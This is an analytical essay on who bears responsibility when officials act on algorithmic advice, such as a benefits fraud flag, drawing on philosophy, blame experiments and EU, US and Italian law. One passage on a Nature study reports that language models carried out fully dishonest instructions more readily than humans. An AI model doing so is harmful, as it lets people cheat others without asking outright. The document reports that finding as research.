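Losing an official's judgement does not always harm the person affected by the decision. The head of the Dutch grants department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The student might well have preferred a decision by a computer, which would not have seen him arrive.

Courts can be just as uneven. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trained a separate machine-learning model on each magistrate judge's decisions and compared how the judges treated similar cases. In some cases they differed substantially, so similar defendants were treated unequally. Some of these differences may reflect facts that the judges knew but the court data left out, so decisions that look arbitrary could be fair responses to individual circumstances. A defendant can't easily tell whether the decision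 in his case was arbitrary or fair.

Some people prefer machines to human decision-makers, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach show in their review of several studies. In one, by Miller and Keiser, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had too few Black officers. In another, students rated an algorithm's university admissions as fairer and less biased than a committee's. Public employees in another study considered algorithms fairer for simple tasks and humans fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify. Susienka would also allow an AI judge for people who want one because human officials have treated them with prejudice, though she would rather repair the mistrust. That may be right in the long run, but it would take too long to help a claimant who has a hostile caseworker and needs a decision soon.

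Automatic payment could remove some humiliation. Under the old grants system, officials estimated what a student's shopkeeper parents earned and sometimes asked the dean about his progress. An office that already holds reliable income records can pay a student without questioning his family, and few families would miss the questions. Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on tax records, but the government used them to demand money back. People need a sympathetic listener much less when a computer pays them correctly than when the government uses it to accuse them.

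An office could therefore pay automatically when its records show that someone is entitled, and have an official examine every proposed refusal. It would still need a way to handle unusual cases. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let citizens point out circumstances that the system does not cover, and a charter guaranteeing that a staff member will assess anyone's individual situation on request. This arrangement would give officials more time to listen, but they would see only people whom the system had declined to pay or who had complained. Officials who never see straightforward claims may come to suspect every claimant of hiding something.

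## Who is responsible when a person follows the machine?

If an official examines every refusal a machine proposes, each refusal carries her signature. Suppose she signs a wrong one because the machine proposed it. If the claimant asks who is responsible, the answer depends on what he means by "responsible."

Suppose a caseworker suspends a man's housing benefit because his file carries a fraud flag. A private vendor built the model behind the flag, a ministry bought it, and a manager chose the score above which it flags a file. The model gives high scores to people with large bank deposits, which often turn out to be undeclared wages. This man's deposit was an insurance payout after a fire. Without the benefit, he falls behind with the rent.

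| Sense of "responsible" | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Causing the harm** | An act or omission that contributed to it | The caseworker, the manager, the ministry and the vendor all did |
| **Being blameworthy** | Acting wrongly without a good excuse | Depends on what each of them knew and could have done |
| **Having to answer** | A duty to explain and justify the decision to someone entitled to ask | The ministry, at least, owes the man an explanation |
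| **Being liable** | A legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty | Depends on the law |

A person can be responsible in one sense and not in another. A minister who took office after the purchase did not cause the suspension and did nothing wrong, but she may still have to answer for it in parliament. The ministry may have to compensate the man even if all its staff were careful. The caseworker helped cause the suspension, since she could have stopped it, but she may have a good excuse.

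### The problem of many hands

Everyone in the example can point to somebody else. The vendor can say it only supplied a score, and the ministry can say it left the settings to the manager. The manager can say caseworkers are supposed to check, and the caseworker can say the system flagged the file. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson thought the usual solutions, blaming whoever is in charge or the whole organisation, distorted the idea of responsibility.

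Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that investigators can often find responsible individuals if they apply the ordinary tests carefully. Under these tests, a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that her acts or omissions helped to cause it and she did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Describing the outcome narrowly helps. For example, investigators may be able to identify who lowered the threshold for fraud flags without checking the result, even if no single person caused "the failure of the benefits system".

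Ignorance doesn't always excuse an official either. Thompson says that some kinds of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them, even if she cannot foresee who will make which mistake. Suppose the system used to flag 400 files a month, 40 of them wrongly. To meet a savings target, the manager lowers the threshold, and the system now flags 1,000 files, 300 of them wrongly. The man with the insurance payout is flagged only because his score falls between the old threshold and the new one. The manager had never heard of him, but could have predicted about 260 more wrong flags a month by testing the new threshold on old files. The manager can be responsible for those errors without knowing who the victims would be.

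If 50 caseworkers share the flagged files equally, each sees about six wrong flags a month. A caseworker who misses all six has made six mistakes, but she can't tell from her own files that the office is making 300. The manager could find out.

Blaming either the manager or the caseworker does not excuse the other, because each of them could have prevented the whole loss. The man would have kept his benefit if the manager had left the threshold alone, and he would also have kept it if the caseworker had read his bank statement. People often overlook this and talk about blame as if there were a fixed amount to share out.

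Thompson accepts that this approach has limits, since the damage may be far greater than the sum of the individual faults even after investigators have blamed everyone as far as they fairly can. He does not think blaming only the organisation solves this. If only the ministry is responsible, either all its members are equally to blame or none are, and an archivist who never heard of the model is in the same position as the manager who lowered the threshold.

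The caseworker can also object that she never chose the tool. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) points out that people who decide with the help of an algorithm often keep final responsibility for the decision but usually have no say in whether or how to use the algorithm. Employers also expect them to work faster than before while checking suggestions that they may only partly understand. The paper distinguishes "retail bias", which comes from individual human decisions and has a limited reach, from "wholesale bias", which affects everyone subject to the same automated system. A careful caseworker can correct her own bias and some of the model's mistakes in her own files, but she can't correct the model itself.

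### Matthias's responsibility gap

A patient investigator could solve much of the problem of many hands. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias makes the more radical argument that with some machines there is nobody we could justly hold responsible, however long we look.

He starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and has control, meaning she can freely choose among suitable alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who has control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns his house down is responsible, because everybody knows what a candle does, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

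Machines that learn while they are working break this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that keeps adapting to traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the system has changed its own settings since it was installed. Engineers cannot simply remove such errors either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

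Matthias's argument fits the fraud flag poorly if the vendor stopped changing the model after training it. The same file will then always get the same score, and the vendor can run the model on thousands of old cases before selling it. The argument is more relevant to a self-learning model such as the one used in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

Matthias would reply that statistics don't answer the question of responsibility. Even if 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly, he says, that is no guarantee against errors. But people can be responsible without being able to predict each error. A restaurant that serves undercooked chicken doesn't know which customers will fall ill, and we still blame it because it knowingly took a risk with other people's health. The manager who accepts 300 wrong flags a month is in a similar position. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible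 for selling an adaptive lift without properly advertising its dangers.

He also considers having a human expert verify every output and take responsibility for it, which is roughly what the ministry has done, but he dismisses this as the trivial solution. His example is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. He says nobody would need such a machine if an expert were available to check it. This has since turned out to be wrong, as offices now buy decision-support tools for staff who could decide without them, hoping the staff will decide faster or better.

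So in Matthias's terms, a benefits caseworker who can verify the flag has enough knowledge and control to be responsible for accepting it. But he also says that supervision may be impossible because the machine has information the operator lacks, because it works too fast, or for economic reasons. If the caseworker has five minutes per file and cannot open the bank statement, she is not really supervising anything. The people who decided how much time she would have and which documents she could open, though, had the control she lacked.

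In *Designing for Responsibility*, Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022) use earlier work by Van den Hoven to describe her position. An official is epistemically dependent on a system if she has to rely on it to justify her beliefs and cannot independently contest its output. The caseworker may sense that the man is honest, but if all her information comes from the system, she can give no reason for overriding it, so it is hard to blame her for following it at that moment.

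On this view, officials who know they will depend on a system in this way should ask whether it is acceptable before they accept its output, and they should inquire more thoroughly the more harm its errors could do. Designers have a matching duty to build systems that let users meet their obligations. This is sensible advice for the ministry, which could have asked for test results and refused to buy the system, but it is nearly useless to the caseworker. The flags were on her screen when she arrived at work one Monday, and an inquiry would have left her with a choice between complying and looking for another job.

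### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap and think that Matthias described only one of them.

| Gap | What is missing | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Culpability** | Anyone who can fairly be blamed for the harm | Everybody has a good excuse |
| **Moral accountability** | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The caseworker can't tell the man why she suspected him |
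| **Public accountability** | An explanation from public bodies to citizens or another public forum | The ministry can't explain the flag because the vendor keeps the model secret |
| **Active responsibility** | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | The manager thinks that his job is to save money and that errors are somebody else's concern |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the first gap existed in large bureaucracies and companies before learning machines. AI adds new versions of it because more people take part in each decision and the system's behaviour is harder to predict or explain. Public accountability suffers partly because the programmers and data analysts who now exercise much of the discretion seldom work under public scrutiny. Agencies also exchange far more data than they used to, so if the man's bank record contains an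 error introduced two agencies earlier, he may never find out whom to ask.

The fourth gap is the least familiar, and it can exist before anything has gone wrong. It takes two forms. The manager may not realise that he has a duty to prevent wrongful suspensions. The caseworker may know that she ought to check but lack the training to do it or the strength to resist pressure from her superiors.

A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. Suppose the ministry promises to compensate everyone it wrongly suspends, without asking who was at fault. The man gets his money, which may be what he most needs. But he still doesn't know why the office suspected him, and the manager has no more reason to raise the threshold unless the compensation comes out of the manager's budget. Adding an explanation to the caseworker's screen would help her talk to the man but would not give her more time. Santoni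 de Sio and Mecacci warn against this kind of "solutionism", which treats responsibility as a problem that a new technical or legal tool can fix.

Detailed records have the same limitation. Heilbrunn separates accountability from auditability, the ability to reconstruct how an organisation reached a decision. A log might show that version 3.1 of the model gave the man a score of 68 and that the caseworker clicked "approve" at 10.42. Everybody can then explain their own part, but nobody defends the decision as a whole. Heilbrunn is right that this can happen even when the log is complete. He also argues that accountability shrinks as traceability grows, but in practice the log may be the best means of holding someone to account. Without it, the man's lawyer might never discover that the manager had lowered the threshold.

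Gualdi and Cordella, in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* (2021), go further and argue that when public bodies automate tasks, accountability lies partly in the structure of the algorithm and no longer only with the people in charge. They are right that the work moves into the software. But they define accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to somebody who can pass judgement. The manager who chose a threshold of 60 has to meet that obligation, because a threshold can't explain or justify anything.

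### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises the opposite worry, that one person will take too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although she had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

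One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with clogged pipes. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

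Elish finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the aircraft's nose when they should have lowered it. The official French report described a combination of causes, including how the aircraft's systems gave feedback, while American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised a problem with the sensors and begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on that aircraft. The younger pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated systems and had little practice flying by hand.

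Elish does not claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation had established the cause. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. It also matters whether operators know that something is wrong, as the reactor crew and the pilots did.

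On these criteria, the caseworker's risk depends on how the error comes to light. If a newspaper reports tomorrow that the man has lost his home, she is an obvious target, because she signed the suspension and had the formal power to refuse. If 300 wrong suspensions a month emerge slowly through complaints and audits, the case looks more like the Therac-25, and attention should move to the people who ran the system. The large benefit scandals mostly followed this second pattern. The Australian inquiry examined ministers and senior officials, and the Dutch government resigned. A hotline worker would be at much greater risk if a child died after the worker had accepted a low risk score.

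Elish chose accidents that illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. The operators in two of them had also made serious mistakes, which makes it harder to say how much of the blame was undeserved. She is mainly interested in public perceptions, especially in America, and a headline blaming human error doesn't mean that an operator was dismissed or convicted.

Elish's and Matthias's predictions could both be right about the same case, because hers is about who gets blamed and his is about who deserves it. Even if nobody clearly deserves blame for the suspension, the man and his neighbours will still be angry, and they may blame the caseworker, whose name is on the letter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite a related warning from the philosopher John Danaher that responsibility gaps may feed the desire for a scapegoat.

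### The sceptics' reply

Several philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard argues against both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who think the gap exists but can be bridged. A more recent chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), also concludes that autonomous AI does not create such a gap. The most practical version of the sceptical argument is that people chose, built and deployed the system, and they remain answerable for it even if they could not predict each output.

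Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller take a more moderate position, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss. They admit that sometimes nobody will be culpable for a machine's failure, but deny that this is new or necessarily a problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even when engineers have taken every reasonable precaution, and society accepts this. They argue that it can also accept such failures from AI if the technology lowers the total risk, keeps the risk to each individual as small as possible and meets a strict standard for failures.

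Small changes to the example show how far each view holds.

| What happened | Who is blameworthy | Who must answer to the man |
|---|---|---|
| **The statement naming the insurer was in the file, and the caseworker had time to read it** | The caseworker, and the manager if he ignored the extra errors | The ministry, through someone who knows the case |
| **She had five minutes and no access to the statement** | Whoever set those conditions | The ministry |
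| **The vendor hid tests in which the model often misjudged insurance payouts** | The vendor, and the ministry if it never asked about errors | The ministry, which can demand answers from the vendor |
| **Everybody took reasonable care, and the error was of a kind nobody had seen** | Nobody | The ministry |

Only the last version leaves a gap in blame, and even there the ministry owes the man an explanation and a correction. The sceptics are therefore right about most cases of this sort. Elish's warning applies to the second version if the office disciplines the caseworker for not reading a document she couldn't open.

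The sceptics' answer is less satisfying when someone has a duty to answer but cannot. Suppose the contract lets the vendor keep the model's workings secret, the manager has moved to another department, and nobody recorded why he lowered the threshold. The ministry is still answerable, but it can tell the man only that his score was high. In practice he is no better off than if there were a gap. The ministry could have prevented this by making disclosure a condition of the purchase.

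Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object to the comparison with bridges. Engineers have long-established standards of reasonable care for building a bridge, while lawyers are still arguing over what counts as reasonable care in designing, using and regulating AI. Until that is settled, an organisation can too easily claim that its case belongs in the last row of the table. But the claim becomes less believable with time. After Robodebt and MiDAS, no ministry can say it could not have foreseen a system misreading people's income.

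*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, and that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they allow us to. This has some appeal when every option wrongs somebody. A housing officer with one flat and two desperate families might reasonably be glad not to have to choose. But the argument hardly applies to the fraud flag, because that case had a right answer, which was in the man's bank statement.

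### Delegating a task and accepting advice

Philosophers can say who deserves blame, but we need experiments to find out whether people feel less responsible when a machine is involved, and whether others blame them less. Many of these experiments concern delegation, in which a person hands a task to a machine. The caseworker, by contrast, received advice about one man and acted on it when she could have refused. The ministry and the manager are closer to delegators, since they set up a system to pick out suspects and never looked at the individual files.

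In *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, the economists Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had participants play a version of the dictator game, in which people decide how much money to keep and how much to give to somebody who has no say. Either two humans or a human and a computer made the decision together. Kirchkamp and Strobel found no effect of the partner's type on how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on their choices. This counts against the idea that a machine is a better excuse than another person. Sharing a decision with either may still make people feel less responsible than deciding alone.

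Other people's reactions may differ more. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl report a laboratory experiment on how people judge harm caused by delegated decisions. Their results suggest that decision-makers escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. This lends some support to Latsis's warning that organisations may adopt AI to shield themselves from blame. The finding is less relevant to the caseworker, who delegated nothing and whose own signature stopped the payments.

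People can also become less honest when they delegate a task to a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues in *Nature*, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people could earn more by reporting higher die rolls than they had seen. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 percent when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. Only 12 to 16 percent were honest when they set the machine a general goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

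A vague instruction seems to let people benefit from cheating without having to ask for it. The manager is in a similar position if he can tell a system to "increase recoveries" without writing "suspend people who have done nothing wrong". But Köbis and colleagues measured dishonesty for small sums of money, and did not test officials or show that feeling less responsible caused the cheating. They also found that language models were much more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Before such systems, a manager who wanted to have innocent people accused would have needed caseworkers willing to do it.

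### Who gets blamed for following advice?

Research on advice is less consistent. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports two survey experiments with three representative American samples. Respondents read about a judge who agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's advice. The researchers expected agreement to protect the judge from blame and disagreement to increase it, but found support for neither. An algorithm's advice also made no significant difference compared with advice from other sources. Some respondents blamed the judge more for agreeing with the algorithm, because they saw this as abdicating responsibility.

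Doctors seem to face the danger that the judges did not. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a doctor's treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, jurors judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect doctors in the same way. The jurors seem to have considered both normal medical practice and the AI's advice, so a doctor was safest when the two agreed.

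In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. This is reasonable up to a point, because the AI's finding was a warning to the radiologist. But a system that flags many healthy scans will also produce warnings that a good radiologist should dismiss, and jurors who hear about a single case may not consider those.

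These experiments only partly support the fear behind the blame threshold. Overriding correct advice looks dangerous for a radiologist, but for a judge it looks no worse than following wrong advice. The medical cases involved a visible injury and an accepted standard of care, while people expect judges to think for themselves. A benefits caseworker is somewhere between the two. She probably most fears the reaction of the supervisor who writes her annual appraisal, which no experiment of this kind captures. The public's views may not matter to her unless a newspaper reports the case.

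### Where the responsibility goes

In the fraud-flag example, responsibility seldom disappears. Nobody is to blame when everyone has taken proper care, but this was also true of accidents before AI. Far more often, part of the responsibility moves to people the claimant never meets. The less the caseworker can check, the more of the blame belongs to those who decided what she could see and how long she had. Their share is hard to trace because the threshold, the contract and the test results are in different offices and perhaps in a different company.

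An inquiry can make responsibility harder to trace if it is too polite to name individuals. Thompson criticises the commission on the September 2001 terrorist attacks for declining to do so. The commission wrote that information "was not shared" but did not identify who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which jobs needed to change. Investigators would make the same mistake if they blamed "the system" for the benefits office's 300 wrong suspensions a month. They would need to name the post that controls the threshold, even if the person who held it had a good excuse.

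Thompson proposes using such findings to assign responsibility in advance. The organisation appoints particular people to monitor how it works and to make or recommend changes when they find a defect. If they neglect this, everyone will know whom to blame, even when many people caused the failure itself. Adensamer and colleagues offer a digital tool for this, called Vera. It helps employers and works councils map who is responsible for what before they introduce a decision-support system, and highlights conflicts of interest and gaps in responsibility.

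The ministry could appoint someone to check a sample of the fraud model's flags each month and publish the error rate. Such a person would have had a good chance of noticing within weeks that wrong flags had jumped from 40 to 300. But she would also need the authority to raise the threshold or switch the model off. If she could only write reports that the manager was free to ignore, she would be another person to blame for a system she did not control.

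## What does the law require of the human who signs?

In Europe and the United States, the law generally lets an official use a machine's recommendation as long as the machine does not decide alone. Simoncini thinks the algorithm's practical force keeps this non-exclusivity principle from protecting anyone. In applying the principle, some courts and legislatures ask only whether the official had other reasons for her decision, while others ask whether she could really have decided differently.

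### Loomis and the score that may not decide

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American ruling on the question. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, but he denied taking part in a drive-by shooting. The background report for his sentencing included a COMPAS chart that put him at high risk on all three of its scales, and a warning that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use the scores anyway. In ruling out probation, the judge cited them alongside the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history.

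Loomis argued that the company kept its formula secret, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took his gender into account. The court rejected these arguments, noting that he could check the 21 answers about his record and argue that the score was wrong, even though he could not see how the program weighted the answers. But it ruled that a judge may not treat the score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also include a warning that the weighting is secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

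Loomis's sentence met this standard because the county judge had given other reasons and later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green thinks the ruling contradicts itself, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show a judge a score that is not allowed to change any.

Suppose a judge uses a very artificial rule and sends anyone to prison whose case reaches 60 points. In one case, the crime and the offender's record come to 70 points, and a high score adds 20. In a second case, they come to only 50, and the score raises the total to 70. The ruling clearly permits the score in the first case, where it makes no difference. In the second, the score decides the outcome, which the court wanted to prevent. Green's objection is convincing for the choice between prison and probation, but weaker for the uses that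 the background report recommended, such as choosing an offender's treatment and the conditions of his supervision.

The ruling also illustrates Simoncini's point about proof. In Wisconsin, a defendant who says the judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and usually only the judge knows how much the score mattered. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, added that a judge who considers such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. This record would let an appeal court see whether the other reasons were good enough to support the sentence, but not whether the judge thought of them before or after seeing the score.

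### The Italian teachers

The Italian court cases involved full automation. Teachers complained that the education ministry's software had sent them to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. No official could explain the assignments because the software had made them.

In September 2018, the regional administrative court in Rome, the TAR Lazio, ruled that even software that worked perfectly could never fully replace an official's judgement in such a procedure. The court thought citizens would otherwise lose their rights to take part in it, see the documents and receive reasons for the decision.

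The Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, was more open to automation. In April 2019 it approved automation for large, standardised procedures, but it treated the algorithm as a legal rule in mathematical form, which citizens must be able to understand and judges must be able to review. The teachers in that case won because they could not find out how the software had reached its results. In December 2019 the court set out three principles for algorithmic decisions by public bodies: people must be able to know how the algorithm works, it must not discriminate, and it must not be the only basis of the decision. The third principle requires the procedure to include a human contribution that can check, validate or contradict the automated result.

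This requires more than Loomis does. The Wisconsin judge only needed other reasons that supported the same decision, whereas the Italian official must be able to reject the system's output. How strict this requirement is depends on what "capable" means. A caseworker with five minutes per file and no access to the claimant's bank statement has the legal power to contradict a fraud flag, but she cannot find out whether it is wrong. Almost any office will pass if the courts look only at her powers, but many will fail if they also look at her time and her access to documents.

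### Article 22 of the GDPR

The Consiglio di Stato drew partly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if that decision rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal effects on a person or affects her in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies:

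- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Where an exception applies, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. She is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

Public offices will usually need the second exception, and the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a purpose that a law may authorise. A benefits agency could therefore suspend payments with no official involved if a statute allowed it and gave claimants these rights. If the agency adds an official who approves every suspension without reading the file, it can claim that the decision is no longer "solely" automated and that it need not give claimants those rights. On its face, the word "solely"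 does create an incentive to rubber-stamp, as Green says.

### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the EU first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes, and its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made that escape harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. The agency told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

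On that view, nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender, which made it, generally would not know how SCHUFA reached the score. The court closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on a German court's finding that an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

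Under the ruling, a credit agency can still produce credit scores if one of the three exceptions applies and it provides the safeguards.

### The caseworker who nearly always agrees

If a benefits caseworker nearly always follows her fraud flags, the flag itself may count as the decision, but this is less certain than some comments on the ruling suggest. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that human involvement makes no difference if staff follow the score in almost every case. That is a plausible extension, but the court's reasoning did not examine what bank staff did with each file, and the case involved two separate organisations. If a ministry both runs the model and suspends the benefit, the claimant knows whom to ask, so there is less of a gap in legal protection. Still, the court defined "decision" broadly, and a flag that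 settles nearly every case affects the claimant as much as SCHUFA's score affected the borrower.

A court that applied this test to an office would need to know how often the caseworker follows the model's flags. Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 files, and the caseworker suspends payment in 25 of them and pays everybody else. She has agreed with the model in 975 files, or 97.5 percent, but has followed only 50 percent of its flags. The 50 percent is the figure to compare with the finding about the banks, because that finding concerned what happened after a bad score.

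By this measure, the Polish job-centre profiles look very much like SCHUFA's scores, because clerks reportedly almost never changed them. Staff often rejected the Pennsylvania hotline's mandatory label, so it does not resemble those scores.

The SCHUFA test would apply even to a diligent official who nearly always agrees with an excellent tool, because it depends on the effect on the claimant, not on how hard anybody worked. This seems acceptable where a statute authorises the system, because the only consequence is then that the claimant gets an explanation, a human reviewer and a chance to object.

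Data-protection regulators have instead tried to judge the quality of the human involvement. Green quotes European guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the British regulator's view that a decision can fall under Article 22 even if somebody has rubber-stamped it. Both regulators say a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An office could pass that test by overriding the algorithm at random, so a record of what its staff examined would be better evidence of meaningful oversight.

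### Has the EU changed Article 22?

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws, but the EU had not amended the article by 10 November 2026. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text omitted the proposal to weaken the article.

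The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note to a second compromise text, said in April 2026 that the text kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. It also described a clarification in the preamble that an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help lenders and insurers but make little difference to a benefits office, which has no contract with its claimants.

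The note was a working paper, and later texts may differ from it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament could begin only after the Parliament had agreed its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). On 10 November, the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the text as a negotiating position.

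### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many tools for policing, assessing credit, deciding who gets public benefits, and helping judges research and apply the law. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

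| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| **The provider, which develops the system or has it developed** | Build in the means of oversight, or specify what the user's organisation has to set up |
| **The deployer, which is the office that uses the system** | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them; keep logs; tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them; explain the system's role in a decision if the person asks |
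| **The official** | No separate duty to examine each case |

As the last row shows, the Act does not forbid rubber-stamping. Its duties fall on organisations, and an official's duty to examine a case comes from other law, such as national rules on administrative procedure. Placing the duties on organisations is sensible in one respect, because the people who set caseloads have more control over how well staff check than the staff do. But the Act does not specify how much time an overseer must have. A claimant's lawyer could argue that five minutes per file is not the "necessary support" the Act requires, and a court would have to decide.

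Awareness is also a weak remedy, since Skitka's flight students followed most of the wrong instructions despite a warning. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate checks might work better than shared monitoring, which did not help Skitka's pairs, if the second person does not simply trust the first.

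The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. But Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing of personal data, including simple arithmetic.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a separate law, which the Parliament and the member states agreed in May, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the same society's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, policing and courts, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical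 devices. The duty to tell people about the system also gets a fixed date, according to Digital Policy Alert. Until these duties apply, a claimant in an EU country has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

### National rules in Italy and the United Kingdom

Italy passed Law 132 in 2025, ahead of the AI Act's duties. The law allows public offices to use AI to support their decisions, but the person deciding keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible for the result. In the courts, only the judge may interpret the law, assess the facts and evidence, and rule on the case.

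The law aims to stop officials from hiding behind software, but it puts responsibility on the person who may have the least control over the system. This is close to making Elish's moral crumple zone a legal rule. A caseworker in Bologna, for example, might follow a wrong flag because the bank statement was missing from her screen. If "solely responsible" means only that the decision is hers and she must be able to justify it, the rule may encourage her to ask for the statement. If it also means that nobody else is to blame, the rule protects the manager who withheld it.

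The United Kingdom took a different approach in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the British version of Article 22. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A minister may make further rules on what counts as meaningful involvement.

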